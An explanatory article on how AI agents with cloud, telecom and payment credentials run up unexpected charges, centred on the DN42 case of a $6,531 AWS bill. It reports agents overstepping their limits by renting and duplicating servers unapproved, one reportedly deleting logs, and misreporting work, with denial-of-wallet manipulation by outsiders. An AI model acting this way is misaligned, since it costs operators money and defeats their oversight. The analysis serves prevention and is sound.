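# AI Agents That Spend Money on Cloud, Telecom and Payment Accounts: Harms and Oversight

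## How an agent comes to spend money, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal over many steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Many agents write software that needs somewhere to run, so people have begun to give agents access to accounts that incur charges, such as those with cloud providers that rent out servers, telecom services that send text messages, and registrars that sell domain names. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and whose accounts it uses. If the agent makes a mistake that incurs charges, the provider bills the operator.

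The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) itself only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests that name a tool and give its inputs, such as the size of a server to launch or the message to send and the number to send it to. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and feeds the result back into the model, which then writes its next request. Willison takes the words "to achieve a goal" to imply a stopping condition. An agent that never reaches one can keep spending for as long as the account allows.

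The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models with tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The developer of each application decides what the user sees before a call goes out.

A call to a paid service also needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that identifies the account. According to *Secure access keys*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, anyone who has a customer's access keys has the same access to the customer's resources as the customer. An agent with the key can therefore do whatever the key permits, including things the operator never intended, and so can a thief. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency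 whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers extracted keys from one of its servers, used them to run AI models, and ran up $14,000 in charges in a single day.

### From a goal to an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small theatre tells an agent to put the ticket page online before Saturday. The page needs a server, so the model writes a tool call to launch one of a certain size on AWS. The harness sends the call to AWS with the owner's key. AWS checks the key, starts the server and returns an identifier, which the harness passes to the model as text. AWS is now charging the owner's account for the server.

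According to the price page for AWS's *Amazon EC2*, which rents out servers, charging begins when the server launches and ends when someone stops or terminates it, with Linux and Windows machines charged by the second. The charges accrue even if nobody visits the ticket page, and they can continue for months after the agent reports success and exits. The usage appears as an estimated charge on the account's billing pages and later on an invoice, which AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* defines as the amount the customer owes. The theatre owner does not have to look at a price before owing the money.

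Until recently, a human had to open the account and enter a card number. In April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and registers domains, announced a system built with the payments firm Stripe that removes most of those steps (Cloudflare, 2026). The user logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The agent runs a command that lists the available services and picks the ones it needs. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, Cloudflare creates an account and returns a credential, and Stripe supplies a payment token, so the agent can buy a domain without seeing the card number. The user's only other tasks are to accept Cloudflare's terms of service and, in some cases, grant permission along the way. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with each provider.

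### Meters, balances and limits

The theatre's server has metered billing, in which the provider counts use by the hour, call, message or token (a fragment of text, the unit AI companies use to price their models) and usually sends the invoice afterwards. With prepaid billing, the customer loads a balance first and the provider deducts charges from it. A mistake on a prepaid account can cost no more than the balance, unless the account refills itself from a card. But the service stops when the balance runs out, perhaps in the middle of something important.

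An empty balance is one form of payment gate, a point where a service stops until someone funds, upgrades or verifies the account or pays an overdue bill. Some gates are easy to recognise. If the user's Stripe account has no payment method, the agent in Cloudflare's system asks the user to add one. The web's error code 402 means "payment required", and *Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan (2026), notes that the payment provider ATXP returns it when an agent's wallet is empty. Other services may return a vaguer error, and agents are ordinarily designed to respond to errors by trying again. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications pass failed calls back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. That is sensible when the fault is a wrongly formatted date, but if the account is empty, the model may keep rewording a request that cannot succeed until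 someone adds money.

Operators on metered accounts often learn of a charge late, a delay called the billing lag. AWS, for example, updates the data behind its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. It warns that costs can pass the customer's chosen amount before the customer is notified and can keep rising afterwards. The notification, called a budget alert, does not stop the spending by itself.

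A hard spending cap is a limit at which the service itself blocks further chargeable use. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* presents "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement" as alternatives on the same form. Google's cap takes time to act, applies to one service in one project, and leaves existing servers and storage running and incurring charges. Once it has acted, it is also a payment gate, because Google refuses new requests to that service until someone lifts the cap or the next month begins.

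### Three harms

Unexpected charges are costs that the operator did not foresee or would have refused. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens used in its own reasoning, from its external budget, the money and other resources its actions commit. An agent can exhaust its internal budget by reasoning and retrying, without buying anything. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent belonging to Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, ran up about $1,000 in charges over a weekend. He could afford it, and called it "pretty annoying".

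Wasted debugging is searching for a technical fault when the real cause is an unpaid or restricted account. People and agents can both lose hours this way, and an agent's search costs money in tokens and sometimes extra servers.

The last harm is a false deployment state, in which the agent, its tools or its report mislead the operator about what is running, where, or with which data. The report may describe a website as live when it is down, or a tool's state file, which records what the tool manages, may leave out servers that exist. A false belief like this can do no harm for weeks and then a great deal when someone acts on it.

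An invented example shows how one harm can lead to another. A dental practice asks an agent to send appointment reminders by text message. The agent rents a server at $0.40 an hour and uses a prepaid telecom account with $20 in it. A mistake in its test script sends 2,000 messages at one cent each, which empties the account. The telecom service then rejects every message with the error "message not accepted". The agent mistakes this for a bug in its sending program, rewrites the program four times and rents two more servers to test the new versions. The fourth version puts each message in a queue and doesn't wait for a response from the telecom service, so no error appears. The agent reports that the reminders work. The practice cancels its old reminder service, patients get no reminders, and the two extra servers, which the agent did not mention, cost $576 over the next thirty days.

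### How much a mistake costs

A rough formula covers the money lost on an account:

loss ≈ spending rate × (time to notice + time to stop) + charges already committed

Time to notice is the time between the start of the unwanted charges and when someone who can act on them finds out. Time to stop is how long it then takes to find the right resources and shut them down. Committed charges are those that a shutdown can't undo, such as a year's registration of a domain name. If an agent rents servers at $200 an hour, the operator notices after 24 hours and takes another hour to stop them, and there are no committed charges, the loss is $200 × 25, or $5,000.

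Nearly all of that comes from the delay in noticing. Stopping the servers in half an hour instead of an hour would save $100. An operator who noticed within ten minutes, and still took an hour to stop them, would lose about $233. An operator could notice that quickly by watching AWS's log of actions instead of costs. As InfoQ points out, the log records a server's launch within minutes, while its cost shows up a day later.

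The formula uses a constant spending rate, but an agent caught in a loop may keep raising it. If the agent adds another $200-an-hour set of servers every hour, the first hour costs $200, the second $400, and the twenty-fifth $5,000. The total for the same 25 hours is $65,000. The formula also leaves out harm that isn't charged to the account, such as the dental practice's missed appointments. It does include the added cost of a false deployment state, because a server keeps running up charges when nobody knows to stop it.

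### What changes when an agent makes the mistake

A person who rents servers by hand fills in forms and usually sees a price. An agent can repeat the same request within seconds, and its operator can run many copies of it at once. An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, whose combined spending may exceed the total allowed even if each stays within its own allowance. Khan tested this kind of overspending with sub-agents that drew on a shared budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 trials when the program did not make them take turns updating the budget, and in none when a counter enforced turns.

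Khan also found 63 confirmed overruns, dated 2023 to 2026, in public bug reports about open-source agent software. His full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes requests for spending controls and developers' admissions that such controls were missing. He traces 11 of the 110 to delegation between agents. A second rater agreed only moderately with how he sorted the entries by cause. He chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are.

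People also tend to hesitate before spending more money on something that is failing. It is harder to establish whether agents do, but tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that they are at least slow to predict failure. The researchers recorded agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, both since superseded, as they worked on puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all twenty pairings of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget had been used.

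The budgets were small, at a few thousand tokens in the puzzle and research tasks, and only the warehouse task involved money, which wasn't real. The researchers also asked for the estimates afterwards, so the result is more about foresight than willingness to spend. It does show that the models' own doubts could be useful if someone wrote a rule into the harness to stop a run once the model called the task impossible. Such a rule would have cut token use on failed runs by 28 to 64 per cent, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

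Humans are poor at this too. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. Cloud bills also surprised people long before agents existed. *Google Adds Programmatic Budget Notification Feature to Cloud Billing* (Vijayan, 2018) reported that Google was adding automatic notices to help organisations keep to their cloud budgets. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a post on AWS's public question forum, a learner studying for a beginners' certificate described setting a budget "in order to prevent charges". The first notification came when the spending was already several times over the budget. The learner, who was not using an agent, had mistaken an alert for a cap, and an operator who hands an agent a credential can make the same mistake.

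## The DN42 network scan and its $6,531 server bill

In May 2026, an agent with full access to its operator's AWS account set out to scan DN42, a computer network that hobbyists run for practice. It rented five large servers before anyone had let it into the network, then created duplicates of all five. About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30. Lan Tian (2026) gave the first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, which includes the agent's messages and network members' chat logs.

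### An agent asks to join

Volunteers operate DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) without a central authority, according to its home page. Members connect their machines, mostly small rented servers, over encrypted links. They run the same technology as internet providers, including the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Some members are practising before they run a real network on the internet.

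A newcomer has to read a guide, create encryption keys and propose an entry in the registry, a shared set of files that lists every member's network. The newcomer must then find members willing to connect. Lan Tian's introduction for beginners, *DN42 Experimental Network*, says this sets the bar "a bit high" and lists heavy bandwidth users among the people the network does not suit.

On 9 May, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a message on the site that hosts the registry. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42, get fully connected and create an index of the network. Its system instructions, the standing orders an operator or developer gives a model, prevented it from writing code in the registry, so it asked an administrator to create the entries for it. It added that the user had set a deadline of the following week because the AWS key would expire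 then.

The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. The agent replied that it could not write code without explicit permission from its user, and someone told it to ask. The agent asked and the operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post researched and drafted with AI from Lan Tian's account and the public discussion. The agent then filed a pull request, a proposed change to the registry files that a maintainer can accept or refuse.

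Some members were already uneasy about the word "index", because it implied a port scan, in which a program probes many addresses to find out which machines answer and what services they run. Lan Tian notes that scans are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't object to them. But DN42's *Policies* ask anyone planning a scan to announce it on the mailing list and let members opt out.

### More servers than the job could use

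The pull request proposed scanning the address block fd00::/8 every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). An IPv6 address has 128 bits. The "/8" means the first eight are fixed and the other 120 can vary, so the block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36.

The agent was proposing to scan every member's addresses every hour. A DN42 member who goes by burble roughly estimated that probing even a single /64, a block of 2^64 addresses, would take on the order of a thousand years at 100 Gbps. The estimate is reasonable, since a 100 Gbps connection carries about 195 million 64-byte probes a second and would need about 3,000 years to finish the scan. A new member typically receives a /48, which contains 65,536 such blocks, so by burble's figure, scanning one member's share would take about 65 million years.

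No server at any price could have carried out the scan in the pull request. A workable plan would have begun with the addresses that members actually use. DN42 has a route collector that keeps daily records of the networks active on it, and dn42's *Policies* include a command for downloading them. Once admitted, the agent could have started from that list and slowly probed the machines of members who had not opted out. InfoQ reports the community's view that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough, which is plausible for a scan this modest.

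The agent instead chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across several servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The stated aim was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Spare capacity of this kind makes sense for a hospital's booking system, but a hobbyist whose index fails can run it again later.

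The size also made the scan a threat to DN42 members. They typically have connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, so one of these servers could have filled the connections of at least 22 members at once. In its pull request, the agent nevertheless described the fast servers as a way of "ensuring my data gathering remains unobtrusive".

The agent also rented the servers too early. It told the volunteers that the servers were already running while they were still discussing the pull request. The pull request was still waiting for approval when the operator stopped the agent. DN42 is separate from the public internet, so a server can reach its addresses only through a member's connection. Unless somebody had privately given the agent such a connection, its servers ran all day without being able to reach the network they were meant to scan.

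DN42, by contrast, gives newcomers a standard allocation of its scarce addresses, and they can normally ask for more only after showing that the first allocation is in use and no longer sufficient. Under a similar rule for servers, the agent would have started with one small machine and could not have justified a second until the first had done some scanning.

The agent had described its equipment in a template, a file that AWS's CloudFormation service uses to build a group of resources called a stack. InfoQ reports that the agent then applied the template repeatedly and duplicated the stack, but does not say why or how many copies it made. Applying a template to an existing stack normally updates that stack, or changes nothing if the two already match. Requesting a new stack under another name creates a second complete set of resources, which costs as much per hour as the first. Both requests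 are valid, so AWS has no reason to reject the second one, even if the customer wanted only one set.

### Where $6,531 could have come from

Neither InfoQ nor the blog post breaks the bill down by service, so the following figures are estimates. Five servers running for 24 hours use 120 server-hours, so each server would have had to cost $54.43 an hour to account for the whole bill.

The real price of such a server is far lower. AWS's prices vary by region, and the region is uncertain (DN42 members guessed Singapore), so the table uses an assumed round figure of $2.50 an hour for each server rather than an AWS list price.

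| Servers running for 24 hours | Estimated cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one stack) | $300 | 5% |
| 30 (six stacks) | $1,800 | 28% |
| 109 (about 22 stacks) | $6,540 | 100% |

The original five servers therefore account for very little of the bill. Even at twice the assumed price, they would have cost only $600, leaving more than $5,900 unexplained. The figure of 30 servers comes from a DN42 member, moohric, who complained afterwards about "rogue agents spinning up 30 aws servers". The number may have been an actual count or just a figure of speech. Servers alone would account for the bill only if an average of 109 had run all day. If the agent had started with none and added them at a steady pace, it would have had about 218 by the end.

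Traffic could account for much more of the bill. Cloud providers charge for egress, the data that leaves their networks, and Akamai's *Why Where You Run Inference Matters* puts the price at 9 to 12 cents per gigabyte on the large platforms. Akamai competes with those platforms, so it has an interest in making them look expensive. At those prices, the $6,231 left over after the first five servers would pay for 52 to 69 terabytes. The five servers could together send about 14 gigabytes a second, so at full speed they could have sent that much in 62 to 82 minutes.

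If the servers had no way into DN42, the data must have gone somewhere else. DN42 members may have caused some of the traffic, since Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and the newsletter Last Week in AWS attributed the bill partly to "egress math". A mixture of server and egress charges is more plausible than either alone. Thirty servers running for a day and 39 to 53 terabytes of egress would match the bill, but so would many other combinations, and the load balancers and functions would also have added to it.

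AWS later reduced the bill by 71 per cent, to $1,894. The original amount would have covered a $5-a-month server for almost 109 years, and the reduced amount for more than 31.

Both totals appear to rest on the operator's word. The blog post cites the operator's follow-up as its source for the reduction, and its author had not independently verified the bill. On 10 May, the DN42 mailing list received an email, apparently from the same user, requesting donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover the $6,531.30. One member, Aerath, had suspected a scam from the agent's first message but could not see what anyone would gain from it. A Korean summary of Lan Tian's post, *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, reports that a reader suspected the operator was also a language model.

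These doubts apply more to the bill than to the agent's behaviour, much of which was public. Someone who invented the bill to attract donations would have had little reason to report that AWS had waived most of it. Still, the exact amount is less well supported than the agent's plan, which the volunteers could read for themselves.

### Who approved the servers

The operator gave the agent an AWS key that allowed it to rent anything, so AWS treated every server as authorised. That doesn't establish whether the operator knew about the servers beforehand.

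InfoQ describes the choice as the agent's own decision. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* also says the agent set up the servers autonomously, and adds that the operator had not authorised the cost in dollars. The only approval either account mentions is the one the agent sought for writing code in the registry, after the volunteers sent it back to its user. The server plan appeared in the pull request that followed, but neither account suggests that the operator was asked about the number, size or price of the servers.

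On this evidence, the agent probably chose the servers by itself. But the evidence is mainly public posts and chat logs, and the operator could have agreed to the plan in a private conversation with the agent. Even then, agreeing to "five servers" would not have covered the duplicates.

The agent asked permission before editing a text file because its instructions required it to, but no instruction or limit made it ask before renting servers. Whether it asked depended on which actions its operator had thought to restrict, not on how much they cost.

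### How DN42 members kept the agent busy

While the volunteers considered its pull request, the agent kept reminding them that its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It presumably meant to hurry them, but it also told the annoyed volunteers that they could cost its operator money by delaying.

Lan Tian describes "a silent consensus" in the members' chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. Members asked it to calculate how long its scan would take. They questioned it about its opt-out procedure, and in the resulting confusion the agent ended up searching for users in the chat channel and building a website that gave members' "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent it to a tarpit, a site that generates endless meaningless text to waste AI programs' time. The agent reported that the page contained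 only random words and no useful feedback.

A denial-of-wallet attack aims to make the victim pay for useless consumption, normally by flooding a service with requests. The DN42 members had no access to the AWS account and needed only to write messages, because the agent read and acted on them. The bill averaged $272 an hour over 24 hours, so keeping the agent waiting in conversation for an extra hour would have cost its operator about that much. This assumes that the operator would otherwise have shut everything down an hour earlier, which is far from certain.

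Nobody has shown how much the members added to the bill. The agent had rented its servers without their encouragement, and the operator could have ended the conversation at any time by switching the agent off. The members did show that strangers can prolong an agent's spending by giving it more to do. A supplier that answers slowly could unintentionally have the same effect.

According to InfoQ, DN42's members eventually banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part. The network's written policies, last edited on 22 June, do not contain that rule, but they mention AI scrapers as a kind of abuse that DN42 needs protection from.

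### Was it the agent's mistake?

The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, writing that "the cost too high and much charges on card". According to the Korean summary, the operator then argued that the mistake was the AI's and that a refund was therefore due. The DN42 volunteers, who had sold the operator nothing and received none of the money, refused the donation request.

The claim is partly right. The agent picked the servers, launched them before it had access to the network, and duplicated them. No account suggests the operator asked for any of this. A human engineer who did the same would be responsible for bad work.

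The operator allowed the agent's bad work to become expensive. They gave it a key with no limit on what it could rent, set an open-ended goal with a deadline, and did not notice the servers until the card was charged. AWS's delayed cost data made the servers easier to miss, but the agent had been writing about them in public all day, and anyone who read the pull request could have seen its plan.

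InfoQ quotes the operator's conclusion that "next time a better agent is needed". There is something to this, since a more capable model might have worked out at the start that the scan was impossible. Another agent had applied to join DN42 about two months earlier and, unlike this one, managed to submit a correct registration by itself. (Its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so it did not finish the job either.)

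However, better judgement helps only if an agent acts on it. This agent could recognise that a page of random words was useless, and members had asked it for the calculation that showed its scan was hopeless. Neither InfoQ nor the blog post mentions it shutting down any servers as a result.

When the operator stopped the agent, they proposed starting "a new small agent" with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed in the original plan. Such limits are more useful than a better agent. A better agent would make this sort of mistake less often, but with the same key, each mistake could cost just as much. A key that could not rent large servers would have prevented most of the damage even with the original agent.

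## Agents that repeat paid model calls without progress

A restricted AWS key would have kept the DN42 agent from renting large servers, but it would not have limited the agent's own model calls, which can run up a large bill by themselves. The worst case is a runaway loop, in which the agent keeps repeating paid actions without making progress and has no rule for stopping.

### How a failed step becomes a loop

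Suppose a bakery has an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into its accounts. One invoice has no date, so the tool that files it returns an error. The harness passes the error to the model, which rewrites the request and tries again. The invoice still has no date, so the second and third attempts fail too. A person would soon ring the supplier, but the agent may continue until the model stops retrying or something else ends the run. The same can happen if the cause is a bug or an unpaid account.

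Some programs have no outside limit of this kind. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that searches agents' source code for loops that can keep making costly calls. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and confirmed 68 faulty loops in 47 of them. The most common kind, with 17 cases, was a retry with no maximum number of attempts. Another 16 let the model request tools indefinitely, and 14 let several agents talk to each other with no limit on turns.

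One of the faulty loops is in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. This probably works most of the time, but when it doesn't, the program adds the same instruction again, and the conversation gets slightly longer with each attempt.

Agent frameworks commonly offer a turn limit. According to Hou and colleagues, developers may leave it out, misuse it or attach it to the wrong part of the program. For instance, a limit of 50 turns per attempt does not cap the total number of turns if a supervising program restarts every failed attempt.

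The 47 projects are less than 1 per cent of those scanned, but the scanner finds only loops whose missing limit is visible in the code. It cannot detect an agent that does something slightly different each time and still makes no progress. However, a faulty loop doesn't prove that it has cost anyone money, since the error that would trigger it may never have occurred in many of these programs.

### Why later calls cost more than early ones

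A model retains nothing between calls, so to continue a conversation the harness normally resends all of it, including the instructions, tool descriptions, and every earlier request and result. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents built on eight models as they repaired faults in real software. Input, most of it resent text, cost more than output. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code.

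A short formula gives the total. Let c be the number of tokens in the first call, g the number that each turn adds, and n the number of turns. The first call sends c tokens, the second c + g, and the last c + g(n−1). Added together:

total input tokens = n·c + g·n(n−1)/2

A turn here means one call to the model and its result. OpenAI uses the word for everything between a user's request and the final answer, which can include many calls. The first half of the formula grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the second half grows roughly with the square of that number. A run with twice as many turns can therefore cost almost four times as much.

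Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files, and adds 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, each turn. If it resends the full history every turn, it will have sent 11.9 million tokens after 100 turns and 43.8 million after 200.

*The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026), from a blog about OpenAI's programming agent Codex, estimates costs for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Its figures for an ordinary session work out at $5 to $30 per million tokens, a range that presumably reflects the input and output prices. At $5 per million, the input for 100 turns costs $59.50 and the input for 200 turns costs $219, because the cost per call rises from 10 cents on the first turn to $2.09 on the two-hundredth. If the agent gets stuck at turn 100 and nobody stops it until turn 200, the useless half of the run costs $159.50, about 2.7 times as much as the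 useful half.

Output tokens add little to this cost. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, 200 turns produce 100,000 output tokens, which cost $3 at $30 per million.

A long conversation can also trigger a higher rate. According to Vaughan's *The 272K Tripwire* (2026), GPT-5.6 can cost twice as much once the conversation passes 272,000 tokens. The agent in the example would pass that threshold after turn 127. If the doubled rate applied to all input from then on, the 200 turns would cost about $345.

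### What caching and compaction change

Providers cache the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation and charge much less when the harness sends the same text again. The harness can also send less text by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction.

The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and excludes any fee for storing it. It also assumes that compaction happens every 50 turns and leaves a 10,000-token summary on top of the original 20,000 tokens.

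| Input cost at $5 per million tokens | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither caching nor compaction | $59.50 | $219.00 |
| Caching only | $6.93 | $23.78 |
| Compaction only | $37.00 | $76.50 |

Caching makes the larger difference, but the cost still more than triples when the number of turns doubles. Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached text was the largest item in every phase of the work, despite its low price, because there was so much of it.

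The discount is also lost if the provider clears the cache while the agent waits for a slow test. The next call then costs the full price, which on turn 200 of the example would be $2.09 instead of about 22 cents. OpenAI extended the lifetime of its caches with GPT-5.6, which makes this less likely.

Compaction keeps the cost of each turn from rising indefinitely, but it can also make a runaway loop last longer. An uncompacted conversation eventually exceeds the maximum length the model accepts, and the run fails. Compaction prevents that failure, so the loop can continue for as long as the account can be charged. At four turns a minute without caching, the agent in the example would spend about $2,275 a day on input. A summary that omits failed attempts may also lead the agent to try them again. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective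 Agent Scaling*, built a web-research agent whose summaries include the causes of failure.

### Helper agents

Some agents can start helper agents that work in parallel. OpenAI offers this as GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, and Willison notes that developers can also let the model start helpers through OpenAI's API.

Dividing a task among helpers can in principle save money, because each helper has a shorter conversation to resend. Four helpers that take 50 turns each send 13.8 million tokens in total, less than a third of what one agent sends in 200 turns. In practice, the helpers may read the same files, and the main agent has to read their results. Vaughan, a blogger, roughly estimates that a session with four helpers uses 300,000 to 900,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 to 150,000 for an ordinary one. He describes this as 6 to 12 times as many, but both the low and high ends of the first range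 are six times those of the second. A helper's real cost depends heavily on the task.

Helper agents make a runaway loop more expensive because they all spend at the same time. If four helpers get stuck for 200 turns each, together they send 175 million tokens, which cost $876 without caching. This takes about as long as one agent would take to spend $219, so the operator has no extra time to notice. If each helper can start four more, and each new helper can do the same, the fourth round brings the total to 340 helpers.

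OpenAI recommends telling the model when to start helpers, so that it is more likely to use them only where they improve the result. This may well reduce waste, but it does not limit how many helpers the model can start.

### Reported losses

The best first-hand account of a loop is *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), though it describes one of the smallest losses. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had allowed Codex to top up his credit automatically and had never set a limit. He returned from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The bill came to just under $500, or almost a hundred top-ups.

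A software fault had earlier erased his Codex conversations, so he had asked the agent to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data repeatedly on his home computer. He was abroad and wasn't checking it because his connection was poor. Codex's explanation afterwards was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally". Codex had written that prompt itself. The explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason for a fault without any record of the cause. The evidence for the charges is stronger, because he saw them on his own account. OpenAI did not refund him.

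The top-ups removed the protection of a prepaid balance and split the loss into $5 charges, each small enough to look like normal use.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a much faster case, in which an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from a report on AI risk by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and the published account does not name the company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the company provided financial services and that the loop began when a tool failed on a corrupted entry. Help Net Security's article does not include those details, and Churchill's firm, Workloft, has an interest in promoting its own approach to running agents.

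The figures work out to about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. At $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for about 667,000 tokens, far more than a model could process in a quarter of a second. If these were model calls, many must have run in parallel, but they may instead have been calls to another expensive service. Someone who stopped the agent after ten minutes would still have lost about $8,000.

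The largest reported losses built up slowly. *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, by Jacobs, summarises internal Amazon discussions that the Financial Times had seen. Amazon used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model to match author information with product listings. The project failed after costing $1.8 million, 860 per cent over budget, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. A financial auditing tool incurred about $541,000 in unexpected costs. A project to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000, which went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

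An overrun of 860 per cent implies an original budget of about $187,500. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over the five months, it used up the budget in roughly 16 days. The average rate would have been about $490 an hour, a hundredth of the accounting agent's, but the loss was 36 times as large because the spending continued for much longer.

Jacobs does not say that an agent caught in a loop caused any of the three overruns. Udinmwen (2026) blames agents in the headline, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, but a badly designed program that sends every product to a model would also fit the facts. Amazon's engineers reportedly called such errors "catastrophically expensive", whereas similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap". Accidentally processing a catalogue twice wastes some computing time in a conventional program,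 but it doubles the model bill if the program sends each product to a paid model.

Amazon replied that the reporting had cherry-picked "small, isolated examples" and misrepresented how its teams use AI. Three projects can't show how common such overruns are in a company of Amazon's size, but its reply, as Jacobs reports it, does not dispute the amounts. Its engineers are working on automatic limits and faster tracking of spending.

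### Two stories without good evidence

Two other cases are more dramatic but much less certain. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a user asked Codex to check a product's design and the agent started 826 further tasks. It allegedly switched to a more expensive model, expanded the job into security and release work, and deleted most of its logs. Cross does not name the user, and the $78,000 is an estimate rather than an invoiced amount.

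The article reports about 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the tasks. At the prices used above, that much input would cost about $740,000 at full price, or $74,000 if every token came from a cache. The estimate is possible at the cached price, but it would leave only about $4,000 for the other 722 tasks. Without the original record, the case remains unverified.

The other is a widely repeated story about a $47,000 loop. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a company whose agents researched market data. Two or more of the agents reportedly talked to each other for 11 days before anyone noticed. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* gives the cost as $127 in the first week and $18,400 in the fourth.

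The other two weeks would then have to make up more than $28,000. Unless one of them cost more than the fourth or the total includes other expenses, the bill must have risen about eightyfold in the second week. GetOnStack also had a reason to tell the story, because it was developing a platform for running agents safely. Hou and colleagues found so many unlimited conversations between agents that something like it could easily have happened, but the figure is unverified too.

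### When a large bill is not a failure

Peter Steinberger, the developer who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and later joined OpenAI, had a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million, much larger than any of these users' bills. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* presents the amount as the price of having agents write software on a large scale, not as an accident. The bill averages about $1,800 an hour, more than three times the average rate of Amazon's failed project.

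The amount spent therefore can't show on its own whether an agent is stuck. Checking whether the agent is still producing anything new is more useful. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same task and found that the most expensive runs viewed and edited the same files much more often. Success rates rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. The extra spending sometimes led to a better repair, but it often went on revisiting the same files.

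### Denial of wallet

An outsider can also deliberately prolong an agent's work, as DN42's members did. Such denial-of-wallet attacks are attractive because the attacker can spend much less than the victim. A one-line message that adds a turn to a 200,000-token conversation costs the operator about a dollar at full price. Hou and colleagues note that an attacker may need only an ordinary request, document or support ticket that leads the agent to keep retrying.

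*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested a mild version of this problem. Someone who did not own the agents started a conversation between two of them that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The researchers later learned that a user had stepped in every few messages to keep it going, so it was not a true endless loop. At an input price of $5 per million tokens, the conversation would have cost about 30 cents. The test shows that an outsider can use an owner's tokens, but it gives no reason to expect a ruinous bill when two agents only exchange short messages.

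Stolen credentials can lead to similar bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who used stolen access to AI models and, in some cases, resold it to subscribers, leaving victims with bills of up to $1 million. The thieves wanted the models' output, and the victims' losses were a by-product. Cancelling the stolen key ends this abuse, but it does not help an operator whose own agent is using a valid key to answer a stranger's messages.

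### Can agents predict or respect their own costs?

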